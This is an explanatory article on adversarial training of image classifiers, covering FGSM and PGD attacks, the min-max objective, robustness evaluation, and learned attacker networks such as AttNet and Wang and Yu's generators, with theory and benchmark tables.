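# Learned attacker networks in adversarial training

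## Adversarial training and the cost of finding the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network classifier robust to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. Before each update, the training program alters the images to raise the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label the altered images correctly. Most of the computation goes into finding the alterations. Several research groups have therefore tried using a second neural network, called an attacker network, which trains together with the classifier and outputs the alterations or the steps that lead to them.

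### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added a faint noise-like pattern that changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical to a person. It labeled the pattern alone "nematode" rather than "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

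The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the pattern is a perturbation, usually written δ. To keep perturbations small, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε and usually measure size in the maximum norm:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by up to ε in either direction. The set of allowed images is called the ε-ball around the original, although in this norm it is a cube with sides of length 2ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Budgets much above that don't make sense, because a budget over 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform gray.

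Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the strong effect of such small changes to the mostly linear behavior of neural networks. A linear unit computes a weighted sum w·x, so a perturbation δ shifts its output by w·δ. If each δᵢ equals ε times the sign of the matching weight, every term increases the output and the total shift is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96m. With random signs the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is under 2m for weights of similar size. Training on random noise is therefore a poor substitute for training on chosen perturbations.

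### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the whole procedure as one optimization problem. For a classifier f with weights θ and n training images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, it is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

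The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed perturbation of each image that raises this loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses.

The objective is appealing because it covers every allowed perturbation, whatever attack produces it. If the worst loss on an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier on that image. But this holds only for the true maximum. If the search stops short of it, the loss is underestimated, and in both training and testing the classifier looks more robust than it is.

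For the outer level, the program takes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images and treats the perturbations as constants. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the loss is smooth and the search has found an exact maximum, but neither condition holds for ordinary neural networks. Mądry and colleagues used this gradient anyway, and the adversarial loss fell steadily over training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the same objective.

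### FGSM and PGD

Finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues note in *A²* (2022), so in practice everyone approximates. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the image and picks the corner of the cube of allowed perturbations where that function is highest. This gives the true worst case for logistic regression, but a deep network's loss surface curves, so the corner may be a poor guess.

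Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips every entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. The search usually starts from a random point in this cube. Projected gradient descent increases the loss because it descends on the negative loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps, using α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

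When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM, a single-step attack, at large perturbation budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10. Their classifier trained with plain FGSM correctly classified 85.18% of unperturbed images and 0.00% of PGD-perturbed ones. They also found that starting the single step from a random point largely fixed the problem, which makes single-step training a serious competitor to any scheme meant to achieve robustness with little compute. But when the step was too large, robustness to PGD dropped to zero again, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

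There is encouraging but indirect evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places in the cube but at very similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist where gradient searches rarely go.

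Later work found some room to improve on PGD. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) replaced PGD's fixed step size with a line search, which tries several sizes and keeps one that raises the loss enough. Against an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, the line search lowered accuracy under attack from 87.33% to 86.09%. A classifier trained with the line search was 88.00% accurate against the same stronger attack. The gain was only about two points on an easy dataset, and the repeated loss evaluations made the line search too slow for routine training. Still, the result suggests that a better inner search can produce a better classifier.

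### Where the tenfold cost comes from

Ordinary training on one batch of images takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the weights. A PGD step uses the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. Because the pixels are at the input end of the network, computing that gradient also takes a complete forward and backward pass, with about the same amount of computation, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). Ten PGD steps therefore take ten forward and ten backward passes, and updating the weights on the finished adversarial images takes one more of each.

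| Training on one batch | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | 2× |
| 7-step PGD | 8 | 8 | 8× |
| 10-step PGD | 11 | 11 | 11× |

As a general rule, adversarial training with T attack steps takes T + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same factor. Wong and colleagues put the factor at T, which leaves out the pass for the weight update. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128 takes 391 forward-backward pairs in ordinary training and 4,301 with 10-step PGD. Measured slowdowns vary with the number of steps, and Shafahi and colleagues give a range of 3 to 30 times. The finished classifier takes no extra computation to run.

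More hardware has limited benefit. A larger cluster can split the batch, but it must still run the steps of each search in order, because each gradient depends on where the previous step landed. The perturbations also become slightly out of date once the weights change, and standard PGD training starts a new search the next time the image comes up.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a given attack and perturbation budget. The 7-step CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD (PGD-20). Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy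 under the worst perturbation, since a stronger attack can lower it. The most important figure is robust accuracy under a held-out attack, meaning one not used in training.

Attacks differ in how much access they need to the target classifier. A white-box attack uses its architecture, weights and gradients. A transfer attack computes perturbations on a different network and applies them to the target, relying on both networks to make the same mistakes. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry's classifier kept 64.2% accuracy against 7-step PGD perturbations from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against perturbations from an ordinarily trained network. A gradient-free attack only queries the target's outputs and searches by trial and error.

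The choice of loss also affects an attack's strength. When a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks toward zero and can vanish altogether in computer arithmetic. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the problem by working on the logits z, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities:

$$\text{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

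The logit margin is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one. Carlini and Wagner chose it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) because it worked best of the seven objectives they compared. Their original version steers the image toward a chosen wrong class.

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack, presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, so that testers would not have to make these choices. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a logit margin divided by a gap between logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack,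 uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and it lowered the published robust accuracy of nearly every classifier they tested.

One reason published figures run high is gradient masking, in which a classifier looks more robust than it is because its gradients don't point attacks toward the adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, made the attack work.

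Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed symptoms of gradient masking. A single-step attack may outperform a many-step one, or a transfer attack may outperform a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget may fail on some images. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference, found that seven depended on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Their attacks did not break PGD adversarial training. The symptoms are easy to check for, but researchers still miss them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have exposed heavy masking in a recent defense.

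### From repeated search to a learned attacker

The schemes that replace PGD with a network use a training routine from generative modeling. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN pairs a generator that turns random noise into images with a discriminator that estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two apart and improving the generator's ability to fool it. In the ideal case, the generated images end up matching the data and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this result. The alternating updates can cycle, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and a generator that trains too long against an outdated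 discriminator can collapse to a few repeated outputs.

Some defenses, such as *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), use a generator to clean each input before the classifier labels it, rather than to attack the classifier during training.

The case for a learned attacker begins with the computation PGD wastes. Xiong and Hsieh observed that the inner searches for different training images use the same loss and the same classifier weights, and differ only in the image and its label. PGD applies one fixed rule to each search and carries nothing over to the next, so the fifty-thousandth search takes as much computation as the first. A network trained on many such searches might learn what they have in common, and then find a strong perturbation in fewer steps, or a stronger one in the same number. It would have to learn this while the classifier's weights keep changing.

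## Replacing the search with a network: the two-player game

In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) write the attacker network as G_φ(x), a function with weights φ that takes in an image and outputs a number for each pixel value. A tanh function in the last layer keeps these numbers between −1 and 1, so multiplying them by ε gives a perturbation within the budget without a projection step.

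### One set of weights for every image

The training objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon\, G_\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Wang and Yu also add the loss on the unperturbed images, with equal weight. The important difference from the objective of Mądry and colleagues is that the maximum is outside the sum rather than inside it, so a single φ has to work for all n images instead of each image having its own search. The advantage is that a trained attacker produces a perturbation with one forward pass through G and no passes through the classifier.

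This change can only make the attack weaker or leave it equal. Whatever φ is, the perturbation εG_φ(xᵢ) is one of the allowed perturbations of image i, so the loss it causes is at most the worst loss on that image. Averaging over the images and then taking the best φ gives

$$\max_{\phi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

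Replacing the search with a single network G leaves the training loss unchanged only if G can produce a worst perturbation for every training image. Otherwise the classifier trains on a lower bound of the worst-case loss, and a low value may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attacker is weak. If G outputs zero for every image, the objective reduces to ordinary training.

PGD also gives only a lower bound, but anyone who doubts a PGD result can run more steps or more random starts on the same image, whereas a deterministic attacker network returns the same perturbation until its weights change. Wang and Yu defend the restriction as closer to a black-box setting, in which the attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights. That standard is easier to meet than the white-box one, and a real black-box attacker could use a different architecture from theirs.

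### The amortization gap

The amortization gap is the average loss that the shared network misses:

$$\text{gap}(\theta,\phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)-\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)\Big]$$

The gap between the inner maximum and the attacker network's loss is never negative. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep classifier, because the inner maximum is intractable. Subtracting the attacker's loss from the loss that strong PGD reaches on the same images gives an underestimate.

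The term comes from variational autoencoders, generative models in which an encoder network estimates the hidden variables behind each image. A program could instead optimize that estimate separately for every image, which is slower but more accurate. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) compared the two approaches. The amortization gap made up about half of the total error in the estimates on MNIST and most of it on CIFAR images. A larger encoder reduced the gap. In a single MNIST example from *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018), the encoder came reasonably close to the optimum in one pass but missed it, while step-by-step optimization reached it. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes one remedy, which is to refine the network's output with a few optimization steps. For an attacker network, that would mean a few steps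 of PGD starting from εG_φ(x).

These findings apply to the attacker only by analogy, and its task is probably harder. An encoder trains toward the same goal as the rest of its model, while every classifier update undoes some of what the attacker has learned.

Part of the gap comes from the attacker's design. Even the best φ may fall short if the network is too small or lacks a necessary input. The rest comes from training, when the current φ is much weaker than the best one for the current classifier. Wang and Yu saw this in their runs, which reached points where the attacker seemed to have no room for local improvement, yet more gradient steps on φ made it stronger.

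### A linear example

Both parts of the gap show up in a classifier with two inputs. Suppose it computes the score w·x and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The margin y(w·x) is then positive when the prediction is correct. Let w = (2, −1), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The best perturbation moves each input against the sign of its weight:

$$\delta=-y\,\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)=(-0.1,\,+0.1),\qquad w\cdot\delta=2(-0.1)+(-1)(0.1)=-0.3$$

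No allowed perturbation cuts the margin by more, since each input can lower it by at most 0.1 times the size of its weight. The image x does not appear in the formula, so every example of a class can receive the same worst-case perturbation. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear classifiers with the hinge loss, which penalizes margins below 1, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

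A label-fed attacker, whose input includes the correct label, therefore only has to learn one vector, (−0.1, +0.1), and to flip both signs when y = −1. Its gap is then almost zero, with the remainder due to tanh approaching 1 without reaching it. An attacker that receives only the image must first infer the label. If it infers the wrong one, its perturbation raises the margin by 0.3 and helps the classifier.

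Suppose a training update moves the classifier to w = (2, 1). The old perturbation now changes the margin by 2(−0.1) + 1(0.1) = −0.1, a third of its former effect. The best perturbation is now (−0.1, −0.1), which again cuts the margin by 0.3. The label-fed attacker can produce it only after further updates to φ, and the tanh layer slows these down. At an output of 0.99, the slope of tanh is about 0.02, so the layer passes back only about a fiftieth of the gradient that it would at zero.

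An attacker that receives the gradient as input does not have this delay. The loss gradient with respect to x points along −yw, so its signs change from (−, +) to (−, −) as soon as the weights do. If the attacker has learned to copy the sign of its input, it outputs the right perturbation without any change in φ. But it has then learned FGSM, and it needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier for every batch, which is the computation the network was supposed to avoid.

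### Whether a network can represent the best attack

A deep classifier's loss surface is curved, and the best perturbation differs from image to image. Haldar and Song (2023) prove in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that a network can still closely approximate the best perturbation for each image, given enough smoothness.

Haldar and Song begin with a continuous version of PGD. The image moves along a smooth path that increases the loss, slides along the boundary of the ε-ball once it gets there, and receives a small push whenever it nears a saddle point. The proof assumes that the loss is twice differentiable almost everywhere as a function of the image and has finitely many flat points, none of them degenerate and all at least one perturbation budget apart. Under these assumptions, the path ends at a point that meets the conditions for a local maximum. Haldar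 and Song call this point the best attack on that image, which overstates what they verify in the proof, because a higher maximum may exist elsewhere in the ball.

Neighboring images mostly climb toward the same peak. The resulting perturbation therefore varies smoothly within a region of images and can jump at the border between regions. Haldar and Song show that a network of fixed depth with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can match any such piecewise smooth function to within an error τ, except on a small set of images near the borders. Their construction needs a number of nonzero weights that grows in proportion to

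$$\tau^{-d/\omega}$$

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the count of numbers needed to locate one image among images of its kind, and ω measures the smoothness of the attack. With d = 20 and ω = 1, halving the error takes 2²⁰ times as many weights, or about a million times as many. A cheaper construction may exist. Still, the result guarantees only that some large enough attacker exists for a fixed classifier, and leaves open whether gradient training would find it.

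### Which player commits first

Both networks change during training, and the outcome depends on which one responds to the other. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) treats this as a leader-follower game in which one player fixes its weights and the other then chooses its own given those weights. R(θ, φ) is the average loss under attack, which the classifier is trained to lower and the attacker to raise.

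If the classifier commits first, its best choice is the minimax solution, the θ that minimizes max_φ R(θ, φ). This θ gives the lowest loss the classifier can guarantee against every attacker in the class. This order fits the white-box setting, where the defender publishes a classifier and an attacker studies it. If the attacker commits first, its best choice is the maximin solution, the φ that maximizes min_θ R(θ, φ). Hamm and Mehra consider this second order unrealistic but useful, because it gives a lower bound on the loss.

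A saddle point is a pair (θ\*, φ\*) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$R(\theta^*,\phi)\;\le\;R(\theta^*,\phi^*)\;\le\;R(\theta,\phi^*)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\phi$$

Game theorists call this a pure Nash equilibrium, "pure" meaning that neither player randomizes. The values of the game under the two orders of play satisfy

$$\max_\phi\min_\theta R(\theta,\phi)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_\phi R(\theta,\phi)$$

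For any θ and φ, the lowest loss available against φ is at most R(θ, φ), which is at most the highest loss available against θ. Because this holds for every pair, it holds for the φ that maximizes the first quantity and the θ that minimizes the last, so neither player does worse by choosing second. If a saddle point exists, that maximum and minimum are equal.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Half of the data sits at x = 0 with label −1. The other half has label +1 and splits evenly between x = −1 and x = 1. The attacker may move each point by up to 1. Classifier A predicts +1 to the left of −1/2, and classifier B predicts +1 to the right of 1/2. The attacker moves all the positive points to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. It must then decide where to send the negative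 points, and the error rates are:

| | Negative points move to −1 | Negative points move to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 1/2 |
| Classifier B | 1/2 | 1 |

If the classifier commits first, the attacker picks the matching direction and every prediction is wrong, so the minimax error is 1. If the attacker commits first, the classifier adapts to the attack and the maximin error is 1/2. In every cell of the table, one player would do better by switching, so the game has no saddle point. A classifier that trains against an attacker it has already adapted to will have a measured error rate near 1/2, even though its worst-case error is 1.

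Alternating gradient training, borrowed from GANs, follows neither order of play, because each network updates as if the other were fixed. If it settles, it may do so at a local saddle point, where small changes help neither side but which need not be a minimax solution. Hamm and Mehra therefore use a penalty on the attacker's gradient to make the classifier's update anticipate the attacker's next step. They also acknowledge that, whatever the update rule, the minimax guarantee covers only attacks that the chosen attacker network can produce. A small class of attacks makes the game easier to solve, but the resulting classifier may fail against attacks outside it.

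### What the convergence theorem assumes

Haldar and Song have a second theorem, about joint training on n examples. As n grows, the classifier's loss under its ideal attack approaches the lowest achievable value, and the excess shrinks faster than

$$n^{-2/(2+r)}$$

Here r is any number greater than both the attacker's and the classifier's dimension-to-smoothness ratios. At r = 20 the exponent is −1/11, so halving this bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

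The theorem assumes that the ideal classifier and the ideal attacks belong to suitably smooth classes of functions, that the loss responds to changes in either at a bounded rate, and that the variance of loss differences stays below a multiple of their average. Both networks must also grow with n. The most demanding assumption is that, for every possible classifier, the attacker comes within a vanishing error of the best attacker in its class. Training that alternates a few gradient steps on each side doesn't guarantee this. Haldar and Song rely on a classical result that the solution of a zero-sum minimax problem is a Nash equilibrium to connect the theorem to such training. That result holds when the minimax and maximin values agree, but they don't agree in the game between classifiers A and B.

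Their experiments are encouraging but tiny. Haldar and Song alternated single updates of the two networks for 100 epochs, with a perturbation budget of 0.2, on four artificial datasets with two input dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. As the theory predicts, the learned perturbations pointed along the loss gradient when the budget limited straight-line distance, and along the diagonals of the square under the maximum norm. On two of the datasets, "circles" and "streaks", the resulting classifier made fewer errors than a PGD-trained one under every attack tested, even though the attacker network was weaker than PGD. On "moon", the attacker roughly matched PGD, and the classifier was slightly less robust than the PGD-trained one. The loss comparisons overstate the attacker network's strength relative to PGD, because Haldar and Song's version of PGD stops as soon as the classifier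 gets an example wrong.

### Randomized players and what they imply for one attacker

Other games besides the one with classifiers A and B also lack a saddle point. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, in binary classification, no pure equilibrium exists if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for each point it moves. With this penalty, the attacker moves only points close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The classifier's best response is to relabel the region those points came from, and the original attack is then no longer optimal. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every point toward a boundary that the classifier has no reason to move. Most attacker networks train without such a penalty, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

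The game has an equilibrium if both players can randomize. If the classifier picks A or B by a coin flip for each input, an attack in either direction fools it half the time on the negative points, and its error is 3/4. If the attacker also flips a coin for each negative point, the error is 3/4 whichever classifier it faces, even if the classifier is chosen with knowledge of the odds. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove that the minimax and maximin values always agree when both players may randomize, provided that the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. Their attacker can use any distribution of allowed perturbations. For two networks, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which each player draws its weights at random, provided that the weights stay within closed, bounded sets and the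 payoff varies continuously with them, but it doesn't show how to reach that equilibrium. *DUEL* (2026) applies the theorem to a pair of models that train against each other on reasoning about images.

It is less clear how much the classifier needs randomness. In the three-point example, randomizing helped because the choice was limited to A and B. A classifier that always predicts −1 has an error of 1/2 under any attack, which is lower than the coin flip's error. More generally, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes optimal deterministic classifiers for binary problems, defined by which label remains more likely after an optimal attack. The practical gains from randomizing have varied. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack for a random mixture of classifiers, compared with 42% for standard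 adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and gained a little over one percentage point. A mixture of two took about four times as long to train as a single network.

Even when an equilibrium exists, training can cycle without ever reaching it. Balcan and colleagues show that this can happen with alternating best responses in a linear game that has a pure equilibrium. Suppose a weakly informative feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and the attacker has a budget of 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the class +1 average to −0.01. The retrained classifier switches to a negative weight, the attacker shifts the class +1 average to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the average to exactly zero, which uses half the budget, and the classifier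 ignores the feature.

In a simulation with about 2,000 such features and one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time, the alternating procedure reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimizing the worst-case loss directly gave 70% on both. The alternating procedure fails when the classifier trains too long against fixed perturbations. When Balcan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the digits 0 and 1 with one classifier step per attack, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20.

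For a single deterministic attacker network, the timing of its updates matters more than its lack of randomness. Meunier and colleagues point out that against any fixed classifier, even a random mixture, some deterministic attack is optimal. If the program fully retrained φ before each classifier update, a random attacker would have no advantage. In practice, the program updates φ a few gradient steps at a time, and between updates the attacker is predictable. The classifier can then lower its training loss by adapting to the current perturbations, as A does when the negative points always move to +1. Adapting would be harder if the attacker varied its perturbations. Wang and Yu's generator could do this because it can take a random vector as input, but the objective doesn't prevent the network from learning to ignore the vector.

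## Attackers that do not see the classifier's gradient

The simplest attacker networks take an image, its correct label or a vector of random noise, and output a perturbation in a single forward pass. Some use tanh to keep the perturbation within the budget, as Wang and Yu do, and others clip it, as PGD does.

The attacker's input determines how much its perturbations can vary. On a ten-class dataset, an attacker that receives only the label can produce ten patterns at any one time. An attacker that receives noise can produce endless patterns but can't fit them to the image being perturbed, while one that receives the image can in principle produce a different perturbation for every image. None of these inputs contains information about the classifier's current weights.

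### A small attacker against FGSM-trained classifiers

AttNet, the attacker network in Hamm and Mehra's experiments, has three fully connected layers of 300 ReLU units and takes the image and its correct label as input. The label is optional, but it makes the attacker easier to train, and FGSM also uses it.

Hamm and Mehra measured their budgets, written η, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the usual 0–1 scale, so η = 0.2 on MNIST equals ε = 0.1, a third of the standard MNIST budget. For CIFAR-10, they standardized each image, clipped values more than two standard deviations from the mean, and rescaled the result to the range from −1 to 1, so η = 0.05 is a tenth of the standard deviation of the image's original pixel values. On the 0–255 scale, a standard deviation of 60 would make the budget 6, slightly under the usual 8.

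They compared several classifiers on each dataset. One had no defense. Another came from repeated FGSM training, in which they computed FGSM perturbations for the current classifier, retrained it on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, and started over, for 80 rounds on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. A third trained on FGSM perturbations with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The last trained jointly with AttNet, with a similar stabilizing penalty. Hamm and Mehra then attacked each finished classifier with FGSM and with a new AttNet trained against that classifier alone. The error rates were:

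| Classifier | MNIST, η = 0.2: FGSM | MNIST, η = 0.2: AttNet | CIFAR-10, η = 0.05: FGSM | CIFAR-10, η = 0.05: AttNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3% | 99.9% | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| Repeated FGSM training | 13.1% | 100.0% | 58.8% | 45.4% |
| FGSM with gradient penalty | 8.5% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 34.3% |
| Joint training with AttNet | 10.9% | 1.0% | 73.1% | 23.9% |

On MNIST, the classifier from 80 rounds of FGSM training misclassified 13.1% of digits under FGSM and all of them under AttNet. Random guessing would get only 90% wrong, so AttNet was steering digits away from their correct labels as well as making them harder to read. The result mostly confirms that FGSM is a weak attack to train on or test with, since FGSM-trained classifiers often also fail under PGD, a multi-step gradient attack. Hamm and Mehra conclude that learned attacks form a different class from gradient attacks,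 but their comparison includes no multi-step attack.

Training against AttNet looked promising on MNIST. The resulting classifier had a 10.9% error rate under FGSM, an attack absent from its training. Hamm and Mehra took this as a sign that AttNet's attacks partly include the gradient attacks.

The CIFAR-10 results don't support that. Joint training provided little defense against FGSM, lowering the error rate only from 76.6% to 73.1%. Under AttNet, the same classifier had an error rate of 23.9%, less than two points above the undefended classifier's 22.2% on clean images. Anyone who tested it only with AttNet would have thought the problem nearly solved. FGSM training with the gradient penalty, by contrast, reduced the error rate under both attacks.

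AttNet's design probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. Its last hidden layer has 300 units, so before the bound applies, its output is a weighted combination of 300 fixed patterns plus a constant pattern. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and FGSM chooses the sign of the change to each one separately. Even against the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, AttNet caused far fewer errors than FGSM. To cover more kinds of attack, Hamm and Mehra proposed training against whichever of several attackers is strongest at each step, but they left this for future work because it takes a lot of computation.

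### A convolutional attacker

Wang and Yu's main attacker is a convolutional network that receives only the image. For color images, its first half shrinks the 32×32 picture to an 8×8 grid of features. The grid then passes through six residual blocks, which are short stacks of layers that add their result to their input. The second half expands the grid back to full size and ends in tanh. The attacker and classifier start from random weights and train together for 200,000 classifier updates on batches of 64 images. Every batch includes extra attacker steps, and the classifier's loss includes a stabilizing penalty.

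| Dataset and budget | Training method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.40% | 23.70% | 0.00% |
| | PGD | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% |
| | Attacker network | 99.32% | 94.66% | 87.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/256 | Ordinary | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% |
| | PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
| | Attacker network | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/256, wider classifier | Ordinary | 94.69% | 62.36% | 1.08% |
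| | PGD | 83.50% | 67.92% | 60.15% |
| | Attacker network | 91.32% | 73.77% | 49.55% |

With the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, training against the attacker network gives almost 16 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training, and 3 points higher accuracy under 10-step PGD. However, the PGD baseline is weak. Its clean accuracy is 75.30%, compared with 87.3% for the classifier of Mądry and colleagues. When Wang and Yu gave each convolutional layer ten times as many filters, PGD training gave more than 10 points higher accuracy under PGD than the attacker network did. The wider classifier was also 8 points more robust with PGD training on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Wang and Yu argue that a small network can't fit both clean images and hard perturbations, which would explain why a larger network benefits more from the stronger attack.

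On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the attacker-trained classifier had 96.34% clean accuracy at a budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. Its accuracy was 91.51% under FGSM but only 37.97% under PGD. Such a large drop from single-step FGSM to 10-step PGD suggests that a longer attack might find still more errors. PGD training gave higher accuracy under PGD, but lower accuracy on clean images and under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the smaller classifier's accuracy was 28 points lower under PGD than under FGSM after training with the attacker network, but only 6 points lower after PGD training.

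### Image, noise and label generators compared

Wang and Yu also tested how much the attacker's size and input matter. They compared four networks. Two take an image as input and have 8 and 64 filters in the first layer. The other two, one fed noise and one fed a label, consist only of the expanding half. They first trained each network to attack a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.59% clean accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained each one jointly with a new classifier.

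| Attacker network | Undefended classifier's accuracy under this attacker | Jointly trained classifier: clean accuracy | Jointly trained classifier: 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 8 filters | 31.07% | 88.70% | 33.56% |
| Image, 64 filters | 6.08% | 89.10% | 33.38% |
| Noise | 45.27% | 89.73% | 35.16% |
| Label | 11.17% | 88.72% | 37.70% |

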